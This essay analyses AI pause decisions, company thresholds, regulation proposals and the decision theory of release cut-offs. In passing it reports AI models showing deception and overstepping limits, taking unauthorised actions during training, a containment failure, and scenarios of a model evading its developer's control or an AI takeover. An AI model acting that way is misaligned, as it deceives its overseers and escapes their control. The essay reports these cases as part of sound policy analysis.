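Critics immediately questioned whether the pretraining delay was real. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the delay on the later stages, as it might have done anyway.

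There are reasons to believe that the schedule did change. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the same blog post concedes, and another commenter expected an employee to expose a sham. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, so outside evaluators might be able to check the schedule in future. It is still unclear how much later the next model will arrive. If Anthropic uses its computers for other training in the meantime, its products could be delayed by less than six weeks.

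Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's launches "costly" and argued that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the earlier rough figure of $220 million in lost sales a month, a six-week delay would cost about $300 million. Anthropic would lose those sales later, when its next model would otherwise have been on sale.

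Investors didn't appear to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.9% higher (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about a delay. We therefore can't use the price to measure how investors valued a six-week delay, though the rise is evidence against the fear that shareholders would punish any delay.

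The episode complicates the argument over Anthropic's old promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. The company released Opus 4 in May 2025, while the promise still applied, without announcing a delay. In late 2026, when it was no longer bound by such a promise, it chose to postpone a training run. The promise may still have been useful, because it gave Anthropic a reason to have its ASL-3 protections ready. One of the commenters suggests that the 2026 delay may have been easier to accept because OpenAI had recently lost time as well.

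### Why nobody can count the false alarms

The table lists the decisions, all of which the companies made themselves. OpenAI's two September decisions are on separate rows, and Anthropic's waiting period has its own row.

| Decision | Trigger | Written in advance? | What stopped, and for how long | What ended it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4**, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out a weapons threshold | Yes | No announced pause | Safeguards were ready at release | A burden Anthropic found reasonable |
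| **ChatGPT agent**, July 2025 | OpenAI couldn't rule out High in biology | Yes | No announced pause | Safeguards were ready at release | Extra filtering of biology requests |
| **GPT-6 Astra**, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability, and an earlier incident | Yes, for the capability | Some training for two weeks; other work until it met new controls; a large run until 28 August | Stronger safeguards | Delayed research, no figure; limits on defenders |
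| **OpenAI's training pause**, September 2026 | A containment failure | Only a narrower rule on alerts | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | OpenAI's judgement | A competitive cost, no figure |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra**, September 2026 | More deception and overstepping than in the previous model | No published score | The release of this version, permanently | Nothing; OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model | A lost release |
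| **Anthropic's next model**, November 2026 | Anthropic raised its own standard | No | The start of pretraining, for at least six weeks | Anthropic's judgement, due in January | Over 100 staff moved; lost time |
| **Anthropic's waiting period**, November 2026 | Training a model that advances the frontier | Yes | Its use in capabilities research, for 14 days | The calendar | Not yet known |

Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for the paused models, because nobody knows which of them were safe with the safeguards they had on the day of the decision. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections before releasing it, so what happened after the release is evidence about the improved version. Customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed a model that didn't yet exist, so there was nothing to test.

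The releases are only slightly more informative. Neither company paused in 2025, so if either decision was a mistake, the mistake was releasing a model that should have been held back. The absence of a known catastrophe is reassuring, but attackers may not have tried, or the safeguards may have stopped them.

The sample is also very small. Even if hindsight could show that all four stoppages from Astra to Anthropic's training delay were justified, half of all such stoppages might still be needless. At that rate, four in a row would be justified about once in 16 tries. The calculation also assumes that these four are typical, but they are ones that companies chose or were obliged to disclose.

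In October, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Over the summer, the company also paused some of its training environments after its models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and gave each reassigned team security criteria to meet. If companies published such criteria, outsiders could judge a pause more easily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

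Companies can sometimes test part of what would have happened if they had chosen differently. After the July incident, OpenAI tested its usual production safeguards against what had happened and concluded that they would have prevented it. A developer that paused a release could run a similar test by simulating the original model with its original safeguards after the improved version is on sale. If the original safeguards held, the pause would look more like a false alarm. The test would cover only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and the developer would be evaluating its own work, but it would produce some evidence where there is now almost none.

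## What thresholds have governments set, and who can stop a release?

Companies made almost all the decisions described so far under rules they had written themselves. A government can intervene by requiring developers to have thresholds, setting those thresholds itself, or stopping a release. American and European rules mostly require developers to have thresholds. The European Union can also stop a release, but neither it nor any American law specifies a capability at which a developer must withhold a model.

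| | Must developers have thresholds? | Who sets the level? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and its Code of Practice** | Yes, if they sign the code; others must show that they comply in another way | The developer, though the European Commission can object | The Commission, within the EU |
| **California's SB 53** | Yes | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Yes | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
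| **US executive order of June 2026** | No; review is voluntary | Federal agencies, through a classified benchmark | Nobody, through this review |

### Europe's duty to stop

A developer whose model crosses the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself block the model's release.

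Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must also explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors and later improvements in the model.

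If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable by adding protections or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model. This duty covers development and use as well as sale, so on paper it is broader than a rule about releases. But the company decides what "acceptable" means. A company that chose a very lenient tier and stayed within it could follow the code's procedure and still release a dangerous model, unless the Commission challenged its reasoning.

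The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this last power a "request", but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company whose revenue in all four quarters matched Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. That is roughly nine times the $220 million in lost sales estimated earlier for a month's delay, so the possible fine is large enough to change a decision.

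The European Commission's power to restrict or recall AI models applies to the European market, so the Commission has a much clearer basis for stopping sales there than for stopping a training run elsewhere, such as in California.

### Two state laws about honesty

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to certain kinds of incident in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't forbid releasing a model that carries such a risk.

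A company can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level for the thresholds in it, which gives the company a reason to promise little. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A kinder explanation is that a company may set itself more ambitious goals if it can't be fined for missing them. In either case, the legally binding document may be the less demanding one.

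The fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. A company that lost $220 million a month in sales by delaying a release would lose $1 million in a little over three hours. The law's main effect probably comes from publicity, since customers, journalists and other regulators can hold a company to what it has published.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act closely follows California's law and no longer includes the ban. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE, SB 53 and an Illinois law from early 2026 as transparency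 laws, all of which Anthropic supported.

### A secret benchmark and a suspended model

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, reported as No. 14409, gives intelligence agencies a role in testing new models for risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also makes federal agencies responsible for a classified benchmark that government reviewers can use to judge how dangerous a model is. Developers submit to review voluntarily.

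Secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the test questions and attackers from learning which tasks the government considers most dangerous. But the public can't tell what thresholds the agencies have set or whether a released model has crossed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to put government-funded research centres such as MITRE between the developers and the agencies. The centres' sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take time.

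A company can be forced to suspend a model even when review is voluntary. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 after a pause was imposed from outside, over the company's objection. It later restored the model.

Wrongly suspending a model that people already use does more harm than wrongly blocking a new one, because customers lose a tool they have built their work around. Suspension also prevents less harm, because attackers may already have used the model. Both differences raise the break-even probability, the chance of danger above which a pause is worthwhile. A government that can act only after release therefore needs stronger evidence, and even a justified suspension will come too late to prevent some of the harm.

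### Anthropic's plan for a legal veto

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the US government a power that American law lacks, to "block or deter" any release that carried a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. They would address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

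In the essay he published alongside the framework, Amodei compared this to the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He wanted outside testers to examine each model, and the government to block or reverse its release if it didn't meet high safety standards.

By October Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico obtained. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how a model would be stopped:

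1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, finds that the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.
2. The evaluator reports this to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release.

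No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

The comparison with aircraft certification is inexact because the draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge that a model is dangerous, whereas a manufacturer must show that a new airliner is safe before it may carry passengers. Inconclusive evidence would therefore favour release. The earlier calculations showed that this is the right default only if the chance of danger was below break-even before testing. Court cases take time, so it also matters a good deal whether the company may sell the model while the judge considers the evidence.

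The draft's figures resemble California's, but the bill sets no minimum probability for "could cause." An evaluator who thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a billion-dollar cyberattack would have to guess whether the bill applies.

Amodei wants safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the court does provide one, because a judge has to see evidence. An official with sole control over releases could delay a model from a company that had criticised the government and approve its rival's.

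### From releases to training

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. The largest change from June is that the law would also reach models before release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them as follows:

- **Risk assessment:** Developers would assess a model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
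- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or outside organisations they approve, would test the models. The authorities could block release, training or internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, but only by following a clear procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, to check a company's safety work from inside.
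- **A waiting period:** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend this.
- **Standards that rise with capability:** The authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain capability level without meeting the matching standards for safety and security.

The last principle would write pause thresholds into law. Like the companies' own commitments, it pairs a capability with the protections that must accompany it, but a public authority would enforce it. Amodei presents the essay as an early outline and hasn't proposed where to set the thresholds. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

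Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, so a company that followed all the new rules would still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Thezvi agrees that the law needs both rules and liability, but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect by themselves. The leading companies already test their models, and any of them could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed little. The effect depends on what happens after a bad result and who can enforce that response.

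### Who would do the testing?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that a proposed federal veto over new models would be binding only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The proposal assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

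Private assessors have a conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them, because an assessor who stops too many releases may not get another contract. Anthropic's draft bill lets companies pay evaluators as long as this doesn't affect their independence, which is hard to verify. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework had proposed to rate evaluators and assign them to companies. That was a better answer, because no company could shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

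AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several designs, which differ mainly in how much judgement they require. The simplest are limits on inputs. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers, or use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Auditors can check such limits fairly easily, and the same limit applies to every company.

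If a government could run it well, the project would prefer a legal limit on risk itself. Several outside assessors with full access to a company would estimate its chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. The limit might be, for example, 1% per company per month, which the project calls enormously high compared with aviation. Three companies at that limit for a year and a half would together run a risk of about 42%. The project arrived at the 1% limit by asking what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, and it assumes that an unrestrained race would carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover.

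One advantage of writing down a risk limit is that people can object to it. Most would reject a limit of 1% a month if asked directly, but a capability threshold could permit the same risk without anyone noticing. However, nobody can measure such a risk, and a government could pressure the assessors in order to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder but harder to use against a single company. For a first law, a limit on computing power or a capability threshold therefore looks safer than a risk limit, even though a risk limit is closer to what the public cares about.

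### OpenAI's shared thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its call for shared capability thresholds and a cap on how far AI may surpass people. The main difference between the proposals is who decides, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Anthropic relies on the law. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

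OpenAI is more specific about measurement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers use perplexity as a shared yardstick, and the company calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. To calculate it, testers give the model a text one piece at a time and record the probability, p, that the model assigned to each piece that actually came next. Then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

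If the model gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity is available during training, and it is a single number that improves fairly smoothly as models grow. A model also can't score well on it by recognising a test and behaving nicely.

As Pachocki concedes, the values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies split text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models find the same passage equally predictable overall, but one company splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first model gives each piece a probability of 1/4, the second must give each of its pieces 1/2, because (1/4)^100 = (1/2)^200. The first model then has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. If a rule required extra safeguards below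 a perplexity of 3, only the second company would need them.

An outside tester could fix this by measuring predictability per character on the same hidden text. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but it calculates them from its own internal code, so outsiders still couldn't repeat the calculation to verify them.

Perplexity's failure to capture step-by-step reasoning is harder to fix. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one could plan a long cyberattack. Perplexity therefore seems most useful as an early trigger for closer study, much like a compute threshold. Diario TI reports that Amodei also welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability.

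### Who would write the rules?

Leading developers have written both proposals, and the industry also plans its own standards body. One obvious objection is that established companies will write rules that suit them. When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar charge in November. He argued that rules written for laboratories that can afford "armies of lawyers" help them shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it.

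The complaint about officials is partly unfair, since Anthropic's June and October proposals both tried to limit the government's discretion. The complaint about start-ups is overstated, because Anthropic's cut-offs would exempt any company without large AI revenues or a very large research budget. But a company that grew past those cut-offs would face rules shaped by its older competitors.

The choice of measure could also favour some companies, though less obviously. Strict safeguard standards would help a company that is good at building safeguards but behind on capability, while a threshold based on perplexity would help one whose models reason unusually well. An industry body makes this worse if only developers have votes, and it can't stop a release by a company that leaves unless a government gives it legal force. Public officials or independent scientists could set the thresholds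 after hearing from the companies, as happens in other industries where the manufacturers know the most.

Others object to regulation itself. The investor David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules. Some politicians think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

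For now, American developers have only made voluntary promises to the federal government, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its promise would be enough to endanger the public. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Some in Congress have instead tried to stop states from making their own rules, and in 2025 they tried to do this without offering any federal rules in return.

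The politics may shift soon, because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and their leaders have called for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up.

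## Can one threshold represent both the developer and the public?

One threshold can apply to both a developer and the public, but it can represent both only if they weigh a dangerous release against a needless pause in the same way. In the example used so far, the public considers a dangerous release 99 times as bad as a needless pause, while the developer, which bears little of the harm, considers it only 4 times as bad.

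People who call for common thresholds may want different things. Some want everyone to use the same test, so that a score means the same thing to everyone. Others want the same cut-off score, so that everyone pauses at the same result. A few may hope for shared values, meaning that everyone agrees on how bad a needless pause is compared with an unsafe release. A shared test is the easiest to arrange, but people who use the same test can still disagree about the cut-off.

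Doctors often set different thresholds for the same decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that a tumour is malignant. In discussions, clinicians from several countries gave cut-offs for advanced surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. A doctor at the low end accepts up to 19 needless operations for each cancer treated, and a doctor at the high end accepts up to 3 for every 2. The weight they give a needless operation relative to a treated cancer therefore differs by a factor of about 13, even though both have the patient's interests in mind. The factor is about 25 for the public and the developer in the example.

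The doctors' disagreement is also easier to accept, because both kinds of mistake harm the same patient. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in automated decisions, notes that when the two mistakes harm different groups, someone has to choose which group's harms to put first. It finds no single right answer and recommends making the choice explicitly.

### What a compromise costs

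The table shows the average loss per model that each party would bear at several shared cut-offs. As before, one model in ten is dangerous, and the average scores of safe and dangerous models are 1.5 standard deviations apart. Each party's loss is measured in multiples of its own loss from one false alarm, so the last two columns can't be added together.

| Rule | Cut-off | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released | Cost to the public | Cost to the developer |
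|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public's best | −0.85 | 80% | 0.9% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Average of the two cost ratios | −0.41 | 66% | 2.8% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| About halfway | 0.20 | 42% | 10% | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Developer's best | 1.29 | 10% | 42% | 4.22 | 0.26 |
| Pause everything | None | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Release everything | None | 0% | 100% | 9.90 | 0.40 |

Between −0.85 and 1.29, raising the cut-off always helps the developer and hurts the public, so no cut-off in this range is best for both. Outside this range, both would gain by moving the cut-off back towards it. Every cut-off inside the range is therefore a possible compromise.

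The halfway cut-off of 0.2 would give each party most of what it would gain from getting its own way. Moving there from the developer's preferred cut-off would give the public 85% of that gain, and moving there from the public's preferred cut-off would give the developer 66%. Both figures are above half because each party's losses change slowly near its preferred cut-off and quickly far from it.

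The developer and the public would each rather give up testing than accept a cut-off of 0.2, if they could choose what replaced it. The public would do better with a ban on every release (0.90 instead of 1.34), and the developer would do slightly better by releasing everything (0.40 instead of 0.42). The cut-offs each will accept therefore depend on what happens if they fail to agree. If the alternative is a ban, a cut-off of −0.41 leaves both better off. If the alternative is that the developer decides alone, any lower cut-off makes the developer worse off, so it has no selfish reason to agree.

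A compromise is also hard to defend as fair. The public's cost ratio includes everyone's losses, including the developer's, so a compromise counts the developer's losses twice. A cut-off of 0.2 treats a miss as about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which neither party believes. The better argument for compromise is that a government may need the company's cooperation, and in practice a moderate rule that the company follows can protect people better than a strict one that it evades.

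Using a cut-off that suits someone else can raise costs by much less than in the AI example, where the developer's cut-off raises the public's cost more than fivefold. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) looked at when to repair a structure using an electrical measurement. A cut-off recommended in earlier work raised the expected cost by 34% compared with the best one.

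### How far a better test would help

The distance between the two preferred cut-offs has a simple formula. Each cut-off is d/2 + ln(b)/d, where d is the separation between safe and dangerous models and b is the odds that a model is safe divided by the party's cost ratio. Subtracting one from the other removes everything the parties agree on, which leaves

gap = ln(99/4)/d = 3.21/d.

With the original test, the gap is 3.21/1.5, or 2.14. Doubling the separation from 1.5 to 3 halves the gap to 1.07 and cuts the share of models in dispute by more than half, from 67% to 19%.

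A better test brings the developer and the public closer to agreement than most attempts to change the developer's incentives. Halving the gap between them without improving the test would require raising the developer's cost ratio from 4 to about 20. Better tests are also easier to agree on because both parties make fewer mistakes with them.

They don't remove the conflict, though. The gap shrinks as the separation d grows but never reaches zero. At a separation of 3, the developer's preferred cut-off still releases 11% of dangerous models, and the public's loss is 1.12, which is higher than under a ban on all releases. The public would prefer the developer's cut-off to a ban only if the separation reached about 3.2.

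### Making the developer pay for misses

Another remedy is to use liability to change the developer's costs until it prefers the same threshold as the public. In the example, the developer bears 25% of the $200 million cost of a needless pause ($50 million) but only 1% of the $19.8 billion cost of a miss ($198 million). For the public, a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless pause. To give the developer the same ratio, liability would have to raise its cost for a miss to 99 × $50 million, or about $5 billion. That is 25% of the total cost of a miss, the same share the developer bears of a needless pause.

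Making the developer pay for all the harm would make it more cautious than is best for the public. Its cost ratio would rise to 396 and its cut-off would fall to −1.77, so it would hold back 96% of safe models. In the example, the public's cost would be only slightly higher, at 0.87 instead of 0.82. But where a model brings large benefits that the developer can't charge for, full liability could keep useful products off the market.

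A company with Anthropic's cash could pay $5 billion, a quarter of a $20 billion harm, but liability still fails when harm is hard to prove or too large to pay for. If victims could prove only one case in ten, courts would have to charge about $50 billion in each proven case, two and a half times the harm, to average $5 billion across all ten. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of damage, the developer's quarter would be $2.5 trillion, more than the company is worth.

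A charge at the time of release avoids both problems. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to that pandemic, the developer could pay 1/10,000 of $2.5 trillion, or $250 million, whether or not anything went wrong. An insurance premium would work in much the same way if any insurer could cover the loss. But someone has to estimate that chance, and the developer would save money by arguing that it is 1 in 100,000.

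Authorities can fine a developer for breaking a rule without proving harm or agreeing on its size, but the rule must be clear enough to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that what counts as a violation under California's law remains legally unclear. Authorities also still have to choose the cut-off that a fine would enforce.

### Paying the developer to pause

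The public could also compensate the developer. Moving from the developer's cut-off to the public's would cost the developer about $24 million per model on average and save everyone else about $700 million. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. They would then have no reason to settle for 0.2, because the public's cut-off leaves the most money to share.

In practice the bargain is hard to make. The people who would benefit include nearly everyone on Earth, so a government would have to negotiate for them, but most of them live under other governments. Paying for pauses would also encourage companies to build models that alarm the authorities, or to announce releases they never intended to make. Many people would also object to paying a company to stop endangering them.

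A government could offer a non-cash benefit, such as quicker reviews, to developers that accept a strict cut-off. This would reduce a developer's losses from a false alarm without paying it for dangerous work. But quicker reviews would reduce only the losses caused by delay, so the developer would still want a more lenient cut-off for models it expected to fail.

### Two cut-offs instead of one

Unlike the options so far, which either release a model or hold it back, a graded response includes a middle option. The developer could release a model that scores below −0.85, where both parties prefer release, and pause one that scores above 1.29, where both prefer a pause. Between those scores, where they disagree, the developer could offer the model only to vetted users or wait for an outside review.

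British nuclear regulators use two limits in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues add that a company whose risk falls between two such limits could be required to gather more information or notify the authorities, instead of reducing the risk as far as is practicable. They report complaints that the "practicable" standard is vague and can lead to harmful caution.

Whether the middle option satisfies both parties depends on how well it works. Two invented cases show the range:

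| Vetted access | Cost to the public | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 30% of the benefit and leaves 5% of the harm | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Loses 50% of the benefit and leaves 20% of the harm | 1.31 | 0.44 |
| For comparison: a single cut-off of 0.2 | 1.34 | 0.42 |

With good vetting, adding a stage of restricted access serves the public better than any single cut-off could, and serves the developer almost as well as choosing alone would. The extra stage achieves almost nothing if the vetting is mediocre, so most of the effort should go into checking who gets access and what they do with it.

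Developers have given less attention to who may obtain a capability than to the thresholds themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that safety frameworks and compute rules cover what developers should do as capability rises, but include little about who may obtain it. The paper proposes tiers of access that would reuse developers' existing thresholds and tests. OpenAI's restricted release of Astra's cyber features resembles such a tier, though the company chose the users itself.

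With a graded response, the developer and the public would still disagree about where to draw the lines. If good vetting were available, the public would want it to start at a score of −1.62 and would want a full pause above 0.91. The developer would want vetting to start at 0.52 and a pause only above 3.05. Their preferred starting points for each measure are 2.14 apart, the same gap as with a single cut-off, because the formula for the gap applies to any step from a weaker measure to a stronger one. The graded response does change how much a party loses when it doesn't get its way, and it creates a range, from 0.52 to 0.91, in which both parties would choose vetted access.

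### When they also disagree about the danger

The calculations so far assume that the developer and the public both think one model in ten is dangerous. If one of them thought it was one in a hundred, their cut-offs would differ by 1.60 even if they had the same values. If the developer cared less about misses and also thought dangerous models were rarer, its cut-off would differ from the public's by 3.74.

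John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining people's interests in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). If a group and its members share the same probabilities and all choose by expected cost, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's costs must be a weighted sum of its members' costs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. When the developer's and the public's costs are each measured in units of their own false-alarm cost, equal weights give a ratio of 51.5 and the cut-off of −0.41. The halfway cut-off of 0.2 gives the public's costs a weight of only 17%.

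Harsanyi's result no longer holds when people disagree about probabilities as well as values. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. The group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an option when another would suit everyone better. They proved that such a group has to take all its beliefs from one member.

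*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) reaches a similar result in a different way. If a group chooses by expected value and follows every strict preference that all its members share, then under certain technical conditions one member dictates the group's beliefs or its values. If the group must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, no rule works. The problem disappears when the members have identical probabilities or identical values, but a developer and the public may differ in both.

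These theorems, which seem to rule out any fair threshold, assume that a group should always do what all its members prefer. That assumption is easy to doubt. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with two men who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to approve of the duel.

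The same thing can happen with a release. Suppose the public thinks a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, while the developer puts it at 10%.

| | Chance of danger | Cost ratio | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.5% | 99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Release |
| Developer | 10% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Release |
| Average of both | 5.25% | 51.5 | 2.70 | 0.95 | Pause |

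The developer and the public both want to release the model, yet someone who averaged their beliefs and their potential losses would pause. Gilboa and colleagues credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with noticing this kind of reversal in 1968. The public agrees to the release because it thinks the danger is small, and the developer agrees because it would bear little of the harm. If the public learned that the developer put the chance of harm at 10%, it would change its mind about the release.

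Public acceptance of a threshold means little unless people know how dangerous the developer believes its models to be. A company that relies on public consent should publish its own risk estimates along with its test results. Otherwise, people may consent only because they are less worried than the company's own staff.

### Pooling beliefs

A group can combine its members' views once it no longer has to follow spurious agreement. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. They show that the group's values must then be a weighted combination of its members' values, and its beliefs must be a weighted combination of their beliefs.

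When a group averages its members' beliefs, the result can depend on whether it does so before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose one party puts the chance of danger at 1% and the other at 10%, and a test then gives a result that is ten times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. If each party updates its estimate and the group then averages them, it gets 31%. If the group averages first and then updates, it gets 37%. A developer could exploit this by choosing whether to release its test results before or after the averaging.

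*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows how to avoid the problem. The group still averages values in the ordinary way but combines beliefs geometrically, here by multiplying the two parties' odds and taking the square root. This gives 25% in either order. The practical improvement is modest, and the method leaves open how much weight each party's beliefs deserve.

No averaging formula helps when the parties have seen different evidence. Mongin describes an urn with a few white balls and many black ones. Two people each draw a ball and see only their own. If both report that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd, each must have drawn a white one, so an observer should conclude that the number is even.

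Developers know their models and governments hold the intelligence about attackers, so each has evidence the other lacks. Suppose both start by thinking that a model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Each then finds independent evidence that multiplies the odds of danger by five, which raises its estimate to about 0.5%. Both estimates, and any average of them, are below the public's break-even probability of 1%. But the two pieces of evidence together raise the chance to 2.4%, so the developer should hold the model back. The developer and the government need to share their evidence, because their estimates alone can mislead.

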